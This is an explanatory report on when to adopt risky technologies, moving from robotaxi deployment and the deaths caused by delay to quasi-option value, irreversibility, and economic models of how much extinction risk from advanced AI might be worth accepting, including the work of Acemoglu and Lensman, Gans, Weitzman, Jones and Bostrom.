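Nothing like RAND's early-deployment scenario began in 2020. Nobody can yet buy a car that drives itself everywhere, and cars that drive themselves in limited conditions, with a person ready to take over, are very rare, according to IIHS. Companies instead run robotaxis in selected areas. Liu and colleagues report that Waymo's service was open to the public in ten American cities by early 2026, and *Regulating Robotaxis* (2026) puts the leading company's trips at over 400,000 a week.

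The New Republic counted fewer than 4,000 robotaxis from Waymo, Tesla and Zoox among 285 million registered vehicles. Waymo alone has since passed that number, but robotaxis are still a tiny share of vehicles. The magazine also cites an S&P Global Mobility forecast that automated vehicles will make up only 0.5% of the American light-vehicle market in 2035, or about 85,000 vehicles. In RAND's early-deployment scenario, by contrast, they would by then have been on sale for 15 years and on their way to accounting for 80% of all travel.

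So Waymo's cars became safe much faster than in RAND's early-deployment scenario, while automated cars as a whole spread much more slowly. At their present share of travel and the national death rate, even automated cars that prevented 90% of deaths would save only about two lives a year. Slow safety improvement is therefore no longer the main obstacle, at least for the leading company. These results don't refute the model, because Kalra and Groves let users set both rates.

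### How many people die because of a delay today?

Slotkin (2026), in *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage*, argues that people overrate their own driving, and that this is holding back autonomous cars that could save tens of thousands of lives a year. The Cato Institute's *Why the Debate Over Life-Saving Vehicles?* makes a similar argument against unions that lobby to delay the cars.

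American roads killed 36,640 people in 2025. To save 20,000 of them, cars that are 90% safer would have to do about 61% of all driving, so no permit that a regulator grants this year could save nearly that many people this year. But a delay could lead to tens of thousands of deaths over time. In the simplified model, pushing back RAND's entire early-deployment scenario by a year results in 28,800 more deaths by 2070.

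Most delays probably don't much reduce the total number of crashes that autonomous cars prevent. If Waymo has a limited number of cars and one city refuses them, the company can send them to another city, where they prevent roughly as many crashes. A national ban, or a rule that made investors give up, would do far more harm.

The council in Washington, DC, for example, has been slow to allow driverless taxis. *DC Autonomous Vehicle Delay Dashboard*, a personal website, displays the 135 road deaths since the delay began. It estimates that driverless cars would prevent 44 deaths a year if they did all the driving, but only 4 if they did 10% of it, a larger share than ride-hailing now has in the city core. Even 4 is probably too high, because the site applies Waymo's reduction in injury crashes to deaths and uses the 52 deaths of 2024, whereas the estimate for 2025 is 25. With the 2025 figure,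 driverless cars doing 10% of the driving would save about two lives a year.

In *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020), Noah Goodall calls deaths during a delay perhaps the strongest argument against research that might slow automation. One of his replies was that the safety benefits were still speculative, but Waymo's effect on injuries no longer is. Another reply has held up better. Like Britain's draft principles, it treats a rise in cyclists' deaths as a possible reason to refuse cars that save lives overall. Koopman also wants cars to meet several separate limits, but once they meet them all, he agrees with Kalra that there is no reason to wait for perfection.

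### Other ways to save the same people

Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, object to how investors and officials used RAND's work. One investor wrote in *Forbes* that thousands would die at the hands of human drivers "while we wait", as if nothing else could save them. Bailey and Erickson point to the Safe System approach, in which engineers accept that people will make mistakes and design roads so that those mistakes rarely kill. Roundabouts, for example, slow traffic and make collisions less violent. Minnesota, an early adopter of the approach, cut road deaths by 40% in ten years.

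If such measures cut deaths by 40% across the country, the advantage of the early start over the late one in the simplified model would shrink from 408,000 lives to about 245,000. The objection therefore weakens RAND's result, but starting early would still save more lives.

Zipper raises the harder problem that politicians may put off unpopular road changes in the hope that technology will make them unnecessary. A measure that cut deaths by just 1% nationwide would save 400 lives in its first year. That is ten times as many as automated cars would save if they did 1% of the driving and were 10% safer than human drivers, so it would be a mistake to delay the measure while waiting for them.

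Bailey and Erickson are too optimistic, though, in suggesting that existing methods could bring deaths close to zero. American road deaths were barely lower in 2025 than in 2016, when they exceeded 37,000. Helsinki and Oslo have each gone a year without a pedestrian or cyclist death, so the methods can work, but American governments have been reluctant to use them. Ann Carlson, a former acting head of NHTSA, also told The New Republic that safety equipment in new cars would probably take 25 years to reach the whole fleet. Governments can lower speed limits and improve crossings without waiting for people to buy new cars.

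### Growing in steps

A regulator can avoid much of the choice between deploying early and waiting by letting a fleet start small and grow after each satisfactory check. Suppose a company starts with 500 cars, a first step NHTSA could have required of Zoox, and nobody knows that they are twice as dangerous as human drivers. In a year they would have about 74 non-fatal injury crashes instead of 37, which a regulator would notice, and on average only about half an extra fatal crash. If the company put 50,000 such cars on the road at once and nobody noticed the danger for a year, there would be about 55 extra fatal crashes.

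The checks need not slow the cars' spread much. If a regulator let the fleet grow fivefold each year, it could be doing 80% of American driving in about eight years, compared with 40 years in RAND's early-deployment scenario. Production capacity and customer demand would limit the fleet's growth long before the regulator did.

The order in which a company enters new areas also matters. *An Accelerated Approach to Safely and Efficiently Test Pre-Production Autonomous Vehicles* (2018) describes a method that groups similar routes and concentrates on one group until its risk estimate is accurate, then moves to another. Compared with choosing routes at random, the method finished 5.64 times faster and exposed the cars to less risk. Dhaness (2025), in *Optimal Automated Vehicle Piloting*, uses models to optimise the start of a pilot programme, weighing its early risks against what developers learn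 and how the technology spreads.

A fleet of 500 cars is too small to reveal some problems. It would not have jammed San Francisco as badly as Waymo's did, and it drives too little to measure a death rate. A regulator would need to rehearse mass failures separately and have the power to shrink a fleet if a later check went badly. Shrinking a fleet of 500 taxis is easy, but shrinking a larger one is much harder once people have sold their own cars and the city has closed bus routes.

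## How does irreversibility change the decision?

If a city closes its bus routes because driverless taxis have taken the passengers, it can't easily bring the buses back if the taxis work poorly. By then a developer may have built flats on the depots, and the bus drivers will have found other work. A decision is irreversible when nobody can undo it at reasonable cost. The simple benefit-cost rule leaves this out, because it compares average gains with average losses as if the city had to choose once, today.

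Irreversible harm, such as a death, is a different problem from irreversible adoption, which happens when people no longer have the skills, roads or firms they would need to return to the old way. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people, but regulators could still ground the aircraft. A driverless taxi fleet that never hurts anyone could be much harder to remove if the city has rebuilt its streets around it.

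In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2008) notes that every loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs only one way. He describes two more useful meanings of the word. Economists use it to argue that when information is missing, it is worth paying to keep choices open. Environmental ethicists use it for losses that nothing else can replace, such as an extinct species. Only the economists' meaning gives a reason to spend extra on precautions.

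The ledger omits the choices people lose when a decision can't be reversed. It does account for the permanence of death, through the value of a statistical life, because people know death is permanent when they decide what pay they want for a dangerous job.

### What waiting is worth

Weighing benefits against failures can leave out what economists call quasi-option value, the value of keeping a choice open because better information may arrive. Arrow and Fisher (1974) introduced the concept in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* for decisions such as whether to develop wild land. In *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, Henry (1974) studied a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain future values with averages will take irreversible steps too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

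This example uses the bus routes and invented figures. If the taxis prove reliable, closing the routes saves the city $10 million a year for ten years. If they don't, closing the routes costs the city $12 million a year. The council thinks there is a 60% chance that the taxis will be reliable, and running them alongside the buses for two years would show whether they are. The table ignores discounting.

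| Choice | Calculation | Expected value ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the buses for good | | 0 |
| Close them for good now | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 | 12 |
| Wait two years, then close them only if the taxis are reliable | 0.6 × 80 | 48 |
| Wait two years, learn nothing, then close them anyway | 0.6 × 80 − 0.4 × 96 | 9.6 |
| Close them now but store them, and reopen after two years if necessary | 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 24 | 50.4, less the cost of storage |

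Closing the buses now would pass the ordinary test, because its expected net benefit of $12 million is above zero. But waiting is worth $36 million more. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, defines quasi-option value as this difference between the value of waiting and the value of the better immediate commitment. An irreversible step must be better than both waiting and doing nothing, so its expected benefits must exceed its expected costs by a margin. Here the council would need to be 86% sure of the taxis before closing the buses for good, while the ordinary test requires only 55%.

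The gain from waiting comes from choosing after the answer is known. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, derives it from a general fact about averages:

E[max(*A*, *B*)] ≥ max(E[*A*], E[*B*])

Here *A* and *B* are the uncertain values of two choices, and E is the average over all possible outcomes. Someone who picks the better choice each time does at least as well, on average, as someone who must pick in advance. In the bus example, the information is worth $38.4 million (48 − 9.6). Waiting two years costs $2.4 million (12 − 9.6), which leaves the $36 million.

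If the council learns nothing during the two years, waiting only loses money. The OECD makes the same point about ignorance that nobody can resolve. Anyone who calls for delay should therefore say what people will find out in the meantime, and how.

There are few estimates of how large quasi-option value is in practice, and they disagree. In a study of Costa Rican forests described by the OECD, quasi-option value justified some extra conservation but mattered much less than ordinary questions, such as how to value the forests' benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, the price respondents put on giving up the chance to learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2005), in *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, conclude that the theoretical case for holding back applies more widely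 than economists had recognised, but that it can fail when people strongly dislike shifting consumption from one period to another.

### A technology that improves quickly and might go wrong

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, apply this reasoning to a technology that, like generative AI, could spread through a whole economy. In their model, each sector uses an old technology and can switch to a new one that improves faster. There is some chance of a "disaster", meaning that the new technology turns out to have very harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. Sectors that have already switched may then be unable to go back. Their example is schools, which might be unable to remove chatbots even after it became clear that pupils were learning less.

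Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming, but each year without one makes it less likely. Until a disaster comes, a sector should use the new technology only if

α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη [ *Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ) ]

The left side is the sector's gain this year. *Q*ₙ and *Q*ₒ are the quality of the new and old technologies, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector.

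The right side is the expected loss from being trapped. It is the product of the chance that a disaster is coming (μ), the yearly rate at which it arrives if it is coming (λ), the chance that the sector can't switch back (η), and what a trapped sector would lose. A trapped sector would give up everything the old technology would have produced, which grows at rate *g*ₒ and which people discount at rate ρ. It would also suffer damage of δ per unit of the new technology's quality, and the excess of that damage over what the technology produces grows at rate *g*ₙ.

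In the worked example, the old and new technologies start out equally good, the old one improves by 2% a year, and the discount rate is 4%. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output, and half the sectors that have switched can't go back. A disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years to arrive on average. The initial chance of a disaster is set at 20%, double the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser disasters.

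Acemoglu and Lensman find that full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8%. The table applies their condition at ten-year intervals, assuming no disaster has happened.

| Year | Chance that a disaster is still coming | Sectors using the new technology, 2.6% growth | Sectors using it, 3.8% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 0% | 0% |
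| 10 | 13% | 0% | under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption starts slowly because the new technology is at first hardly better than the old one, so there is little benefit to justify the risk. It speeds up because the damage a sector can tolerate is roughly inversely proportional to the chance of disaster. The tolerable damage about doubles when that chance falls from 20% to 10%, and also when it falls from 4% to 2%. The later declines are small in percentage points, but they allow far more sectors to adopt the technology.

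The last column is more surprising, because adoption of the faster-growing technology starts a little earlier but then falls far behind. One example is a sector in year 30 whose damage would be twice its output, with the old technology's yearly output set to 1. With 2.6% growth, switching gains the sector 0.20 a year against an expected loss of 0.18, so it should switch. With 3.8% growth, the gain rises to 0.72, but the expected loss rises to 1.20 because the damage grows along with the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman add that when future output grows almost as fast as people discount it, a short delay sacrifices little of the enormous total.

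This result depends heavily on the assumption that a trapped sector stays trapped forever. At 3.8% growth and a 4% discount rate, permanent damage counts for 500 times its first-year amount. If people could free the sector after 20 years, its expected loss in year 30 would drop from 1.20 to about 0.07, and it should switch without hesitation. The faster technology would then have a stronger case than the slower one. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) also shows that faster growth justifies faster adoption if damage doesn't grow with the technology's quality, or in sectors where the damage is smaller than what the technology produces. So the paradox applies to technologies whose harms grow with their abilities and last for a very long time. It fits driverless cars poorly, because they probably do less damage as they improve.

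The model gives a stronger reason to expect companies to switch too early, which is that they bear only part of the damage. If a company bore only the square root of the damage to society, so that damage of four times its output counted as twice its output, full adoption at 2.6% growth would take about 30 years instead of 43. A tax on using the new technology could correct this, but a uniform tax can't change which sectors adopt it first. Acemoglu and Lensman mention disinformation, which might be disastrous for democracy but still profitable for social media platforms. For such cases they propose keeping the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until the risk has fallen, while the others choose freely.

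### When only use reveals the harm

In that model, people learn about the danger at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology. Acemoglu and Lensman say they assumed this for simplicity and that early adoption might help people learn. Gans (2024) examines what follows if learning requires use, in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (published in *Economic Policy* in 2025). Researchers can test in a laboratory whether a chatbot gives wrong answers, but they can't easily find out there what happens to a school when every pupil has one, because pupils and teachers will change how they behave. If the important harms are of that sort, a pause delays the evidence about them as well as the benefits.

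Gans's model has two periods. Suppose the technology brings a benefit of 1 in each period. If it is harmful, it also does damage of 4, and the second period counts for 0.9 of the first. A share *x* of the economy adopts the technology in the first period. If the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out by the second period is also *x*, rising from zero with no adoption to certainty with full adoption.

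With a 30% chance of harm, adopting everywhere in the first period has an expected value of 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.2. If the decision is reversible, though, the planner can drop the technology if it proves harmful. The 70% chance that it is safe and brings another 1 in the second period is worth 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63 in advance, which raises the total to +0.43. The planner should therefore adopt despite the expected first-period loss, because using the technology is the only way to learn whether it is safe.

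If adoption is irreversible, full adoption at the same odds is worth −0.38, since discovering the harm no longer helps. For a chance of harm *p*, the value of adopting a share *x* at first, and everything later if no harm appears, is

(*x* + 0.9)(1 − 4*p*) + 2.7*p* × *x*(1 − *x*)

The first part is the plan's value if nobody learns anything. The second is the value of learning, which is zero when nobody adopts, because there is no evidence, and zero when everybody does, because they are all locked in and the evidence can't protect anyone. At a 30% chance of harm, the total is negative for every *x* at which the planner would go on to adopt everywhere. Smaller trials also produce a net loss, so it is best not to adopt at all.

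| Chance of harm | Best first step if reversible | Value | Best first step if irreversible | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Adopt everywhere | 1.41 | Adopt everywhere | 1.14 |
| 20% | Adopt everywhere | 0.92 | Adopt 69% | 0.43 |
| 28% | Adopt everywhere | 0.53 | Adopt 42% | 0.03 |
| 30% | Adopt everywhere | 0.43 | Don't adopt | 0 |
| 40% | Don't adopt | 0 | Don't adopt | 0 |

If an irreversible technology has a 20% chance of causing harm, it is still worth having on average, but keeping 31% of the economy from adopting it in the first period raises the expected value from 0.38 to 0.43. If no harm appears in that period, the chance of harm falls to about 7% and everyone can adopt. At a 28% chance of harm, the technology has a negative expected value, but a large trial is still barely worth running for the information.

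In the reversible case, full adoption pays up to a 39% chance of harm. (The January 2024 draft prints a formula that would put this limit at 61%, but a sign in it is wrong. At 50%, full adoption loses 0.55.)

Laboratory tests can be worth waiting for even if they are imperfect. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's argument, overlooks this when it concludes that if a pause can't teach anything, people must push forward unless they are really worried. With the numbers above and a 30% chance of harm, waiting one period for tests is better than adopting everywhere if the tests would catch a real harm at least three times out of four.

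Learning usually doesn't require most of the economy to adopt a system, either. Waymo needed only a few thousand cars to learn most of what matters in warm cities. Gans assumes that a trial with 10% of users has a 10% chance of revealing a real harm. If that chance were 90% instead, and the chance of harm were 30%, the trial would be worth 0.53 with reversible adoption, which beats adopting everywhere. With irreversible adoption, the trial would still be worth 0.46, whereas the best value under Gans's assumption was zero. Much of the disagreement over whether to rush or wait disappears when a small trial can teach a lot.

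Gans seems to accept this as practical advice, and *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reaches a similar policy in a different way. Its regulator first decides whether to release an AI system at once or try it in a restricted setting, then uses the results to decide whether to release it fully or withdraw it.

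Cities can also learn from each other. A council that watches Phoenix for a few years gets much of the evidence without the risk, so it can learn by waiting even when harms appear only in use. But if every city waits for another to go first, none of them produces that evidence. Gans notes that this kind of spillover usually leads to too little learning. A national government could pay the first few cities for the evidence they provide.

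### Easy to change early, easy to understand late

Harms that don't show up in small trials create a harder problem. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge described it in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time they know, companies and habits have grown up around it, and change is slow and expensive.

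Some technology choices have been easier to reverse than others. Gans (2024), in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, recalls that governments forced a move away from leaded petrol and from the refrigerant gases that damaged the ozone layer, although the alternatives cost more at the time. Petrol cars have been harder to replace. Electric cars competed with them at the start of the twentieth century, and people have known for decades that petrol cars pollute more, but a large-scale switch began only recently.

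The nuclear power industry became locked into a reactor design for reasons that had little to do with the design's merits as a power source. Engineers chose light-water reactors for submarines, and private companies then adopted them for power stations. Heavy-water reactors had lower running costs at first and were probably safer, but they fell behind because they got less development.

A trial of 500 driverless taxis wouldn't show whether bus services collapse when they lose a third of their passengers, or whether people who rarely drive can still drive safely in an emergency. Those effects may appear only once the fleet is much larger or years have passed, and by then the city may no longer be able to reverse them.

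### Keeping a way back

The size of the dilemma depends partly on choices people make at the start. In Acemoglu and Lensman's condition, the expected loss is proportional to η, the chance that a sector can't switch back, which they set at 50%. If a government could cut it to 5%, full adoption at 2.6% growth should take about 15 years instead of 43. Safeguards that make a technology easier to abandon can therefore let society adopt it sooner, although people usually describe them as slowing adoption.

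A pilot helps only if the organiser decides beforehand what it is meant to reveal and what result would end it. A pilot that ends unless the regulator renews it is easier to stop than one that continues by default, because the company has to show why it should carry on. Geographic limits also help. If one district gets the taxis and a similar one doesn't, the city can compare them, and the second district still has its buses and cab firms if the first needs help. But the trial district has to resemble the places where the company wants to expand.

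Keeping human capacity costs money every year and seems wasteful as long as nothing goes wrong. In the bus example, storing the vehicles and depots for two years is better than closing everything for good if storage costs less than $38.4 million, but better than waiting only if it costs less than $2.4 million. A city could apply the same arithmetic to retaining some trained drivers, or to requiring a steering wheel so that people can move a stalled car. Retaining drivers also means paying for their practice, because a driver who hasn't driven a bus for five years will need retraining.

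Preparing for failure can be worth as much as the ability to withdraw. In Gans's example, if better preparation cut the damage from 4 to 2, full adoption at a 30% chance of harm would be worth 0.76 even if nobody could reverse it. For a taxi fleet, preparation might mean tow trucks, a direct line between the company and the fire service, and the power to order cars to pull over.

Liability after the event is the most flexible of these measures. *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* compares liability with banning a technology or restricting research on it beforehand. Gans finds that liability does better in many cases, because a company that expects to pay for any harm will consider the risk while the harm is still uncertain. A ban gives up the technology's benefits even if it turns out to be safe.

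Liability works well for injuries such as a broken leg, but badly when the harm exceeds what the company can pay (although compulsory insurance would help) or when no court can trace the harm to one company. A payment also can't by itself restore a bus network or a skilled workforce. Liability is therefore a good substitute for bans on systems that mostly cause separate accidents, but a poor one for systems that displace the alternatives people would need if those systems failed.

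### Deaths caused by waiting are irreversible too

A supporter of early deployment can object that this caution treats deaths caused by robotaxis as irreversible but overlooks that deaths caused by human drivers during a two-year pilot are irreversible too. RAND estimates that delaying deployment by decades would lead to hundreds of thousands of additional deaths.

The objection is right about deaths, and a fair calculation counts them equally on both sides. But quasi-option value comes from the choices each decision leaves open. The city's fleet is expected to cause 0.6 deaths a year, compared with 1.2 for human drivers. Suppose that estimate might be wrong and the fleet would cause 2.4, and that a year of evidence from another city would show which figure is right. If the fleet is as good as expected, waiting that year would mean 0.6 more deaths.

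If the city could withdraw a bad fleet after a year, starting now would risk 1.2 extra deaths, and the city should start now unless it thinks the chance of a bad fleet is above 33%. If it would be stuck with the fleet for ten years, starting now would risk 12 extra deaths, and it should wait if that chance is above about 5%. Each death counts the same in both calculations, so the threshold falls only because a mistake would last ten times as long.

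Waiting can also have lasting consequences. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, studied cases in which failing to act is the irreversible step. If a town keeps polluting a lake, the trout may never return, even after the pollution stops. An early clean-up preserves more choices than waiting, because the town can always stop treating its sewage later. The closest equivalent for driverless cars is a ban that leads investors to leave and engineers to find other jobs. Restarting the industry could then take many years, and any deaths the cars would have prevented in that time should count against the ban.

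A regulator has to consider how hard each mistake would be to correct. One city's delay is usually easy to end, because companies keep working elsewhere and can send cars within months. A long national ban is much harder to reverse, and a city's sale of its depots may be harder to reverse than either. A government that wants to wait can reduce the risk of waiting too long by having the ban expire on a set date unless legislators renew it.

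## What if the worst failure would be a catastrophe?

Nobody could correct a mistake that killed most of humanity, whereas a city can rebuild a bus network at great expense and a government can lift a ban. Analysts call the risk of very rare, very severe outcomes tail risk. Some researchers think advanced AI poses a great deal of it. Driverless taxis pose little, because even a fault in every car would kill a limited number of people before someone stopped the fleet.

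An analyst can in principle include a catastrophe in an expected value calculation by multiplying an enormous loss by a tiny probability, but the result then depends on a probability nobody can measure. Suppose an AI system would bring $2 billion of benefits but might help someone start a pandemic that killed 10 million people. At the federal value of $14.2 million a life, those deaths would be a loss of $142 trillion.

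| Chance of the pandemic | Expected loss ($ billion) | Net benefit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 0.14 | +1.86 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1.42 | +0.58 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 14.20 | −12.20 |

The system passes easily if the chance of a pandemic is one in a million and fails badly if it is one in 10,000. Ruling out the higher figure with 95% confidence would take about 30,000 releases of similar systems without a pandemic, by the method Kalra and Paddock used for cars. Expert estimates can't replace that evidence if they can be wrong by a large factor. The FAA's crash estimate for the 737 MAX was about 40 times too low. An error of that size would turn one in a million into one in 25,000, and the system's net benefit would then be negative $3.7 billion.

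Averaging the estimates doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a regulator is 90% sure that the chance of a catastrophe is one in a million, but gives 10% credence to a critic who says it is one in 10,000. Using the weighted average, the system passes by about $450 million. The critic's figure accounts for 92% of the expected loss, even though the regulator thinks it is probably wrong. If the regulator's credence in the critic rises from 10% to 15%, the system fails.

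### An expected loss with no limit

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman proved what he called the dismal theorem. It states that under certain conditions the expected loss from a catastrophe has no finite bound.

The argument starts from limited data. If someone knows the average and spread of a bell-shaped quantity exactly, the chance of a result five standard deviations below average is about one in 3.5 million. If they have to estimate both from ten observations, the chance is about one in 2,000, because the true spread may be much larger than the estimate. Statisticians call a distribution fat-tailed when extreme results become rarer only slowly as they get more extreme. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount makes it as thin as the bell curve's.

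Weitzman combined fat tails with a standard assumption about utility, the economist's measure of well-being. In one common version, utility is a constant minus 1/*c*, where *c* is consumption as a multiple of today's. A fall to a tenth of today's consumption then lowers utility by about 10 units, and a fall to a hundredth lowers it by about 100. Suppose the first fall has a 1 in 100 chance, the second has a 1 in 1,000 chance, and each further tenfold fall is a tenth as likely as the one before. Each possible fall adds about 0.1 to the expected loss, and the falls continue without end, so the expected loss is infinite. Society should apparently give up almost anything to avoid the risk. Weitzman concluded that fat tails could easily matter more for climate policy than the choice of discount rate, which economists had been arguing about for years.

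In *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, Nordhaus (2009) agreed that the choice of probability distribution matters, but found that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail of the distribution must be fat enough. If each further tenfold fall in the example were a hundredth as likely as the last, instead of a tenth, the total would level off at about 0.11. It would also level off if utility had a floor.

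Nordhaus seems right to reject the infinite loss. People accept small risks of death for higher pay, which they would never do if death were an infinite loss, so a floor is realistic. An analyst can always get a finite answer by choosing a floor, but the answer depends on that choice. The expected loss is 0.3 with a floor after three falls and 0.6 with a floor after six. Weitzman (2011) was later far more committed to the basic ideas about fat-tailed uncertainty than to the technicalities, and those ideas still hold despite the criticism.

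### Faster growth against extinction

The probabilities discussed for advanced AI aren't tiny. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a paper on whether countries might choose to stop, cites median forecasts of about 5% for human extinction, and surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 10% or more. According to Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses 75% in a worked example of development at full speed. Risks of that size would rule out any ordinary project, so the case for going ahead depends on the benefits being enormous too.

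Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, works out how large they would have to be. In the first of two models, AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society chooses how long to run it. Another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × *v*(*c*) < *g*

where δ is the yearly chance of extinction, *g* is the growth rate, and *v*(*c*) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Americans consume about $40,000 a year each and value a year of life at about $250,000, so *v* is about 6. The expected loss from the first year is therefore 6% of a year's consumption (1% × 6), against a gain of 10%, and society should start.

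As people get richer, another dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so *v* rises. When *v* reaches 10, the loss equals the gain and society should stop. How soon that happens depends on γ, the curvature of utility, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With log utility (γ = 1), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and *v* rises slowly. With γ = 2, the form in the dismal theorem example, *v* rises in step with consumption.

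| Curvature of utility | Years of running the AI | Consumption at the end | Total chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 40 | 55 times today's | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 1.57 times today's | 4% |
| γ = 3 | 2.4 | 1.27 times today's | 2% |

If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the first year's expected loss is 12%. That is more than the gain, so society should never start, whatever the curvature of the utility function. With log utility, doubling the risk changes the best plan from 40 years to none. Jones describes both risk figures as completely made up.

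The second model replaces the yearly risk with a single one at the moment of adoption. It also allows for a singularity, which here means growth so fast that consumption becomes infinite. With γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/*c*, so it is 6 today and can never exceed 7. Infinite wealth would raise well-being by only a sixth. To get it, people who would otherwise stay at today's level should accept a risk of up to 14%, since 86% of 7 is about 6. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would bring half of that gain anyway, at the discount and death rates Jones uses, so the cutoff is about 7%. (Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, which provides the floor that Weitzman's argument lacks.)

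| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Singularity | Singularity, death rate halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

If utility is exactly logarithmic, it has no upper limit, so any risk short of certain extinction would be worth taking for infinite consumption. Jones finds this implication unappealing, and it is a good reason to prefer the lower rows.

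In those rows, longer lives justify far more risk than infinite wealth does. Halving the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5% would double life expectancy to 200 years. People who already live comfortably would gain little from more wealth but a great deal from another century of life. Medicine also adds the same thing that extinction takes away, which is years of life.

The higher cutoffs depend on Jones's generous assumption that without this AI the death rate would stay at 1% forever. If ordinary medicine would cut it to 0.75% anyway, the cutoff for γ = 2 and 10% growth drops from 29% to about 18%. Jones also treats a 10% chance that everybody dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, and acknowledges that many would disagree. The cutoffs would be lower for anyone who thinks the risk of extinction is worse.

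Jones's work also leaves out the possibility that waiting could make the technology safer. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, extends that work to cover pauses. A coding error affected the original results, and the corrected version, from August 2025, shows that some pause is best in certain cases.

### How much to spend on safety

Society can also pay to reduce the risk. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) begins with Covid-19, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP by reducing economic activity in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than annual GDP per person.

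How much of that to spend depends on what the money can achieve. In the baseline case, Jones assumes a 1% chance of extinction over the next ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and a full year's GDP is assumed to remove half of the removable part. The best budget is then 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, even if future generations are given no weight. If the risk is only 0.5%, the best budget is 8.3%. When Jones varied the assumptions at random, the best budget averaged more than 8% of GDP and was at least 1% in most cases.

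The assumption about what money can achieve has the least evidence. Under the model's formula, the best budget is zero if spending a year's GDP would remove less than about 15% of the removable risk. Nobody knows whether it would remove more or less than that. But 1% of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, and a government could learn a good deal about whether safety research works by spending a small fraction of that.

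### Bostrom's surgery

The philosopher Nick Bostrom takes the argument from longer lives much further. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, so for people now alive, never building it isn't safe either. Suppose they have 40 years left on average, and that superintelligence would give everyone the yearly death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. That would mean a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching it immediately raises life expectancy if

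(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

where *x* is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the limit would be 33%, not far from Jones's cutoffs for a halved death rate. The difference between 33% and 97% comes entirely from assuming a near-cure for ageing.

Launching immediately is often not the best choice, though, because safety research may reduce the risk. In Bostrom's basic timing model, the best time to launch is when another year of research would save no more lives than would be lost to ordinary deaths during that year. If research removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, that point comes at a risk of about 19%. Another year would then cut the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in that year, and about four-fifths of them would have lived to benefit from an immediate launch.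 The best wait is therefore 9.4 years if the starting risk is 50%, but only eight months if it is 20%. If research removes half the remaining risk each year, it is best to wait until the risk is about 3%, which takes 3.9 years from a starting risk of 50%.

Research may also go fastest once the finished system exists and people can test it. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom models a burst of progress lasting about four months, then a slower year, then several years of little progress. With an initial risk of 50%, the best pause ranges from under four months to about four years, depending on the scenario. He suggests moving quickly until the system exists, then pausing briefly before deploying it widely. He warns that a badly designed pause could push the work to less careful developers or become a permanent ban, and says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular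 policy.

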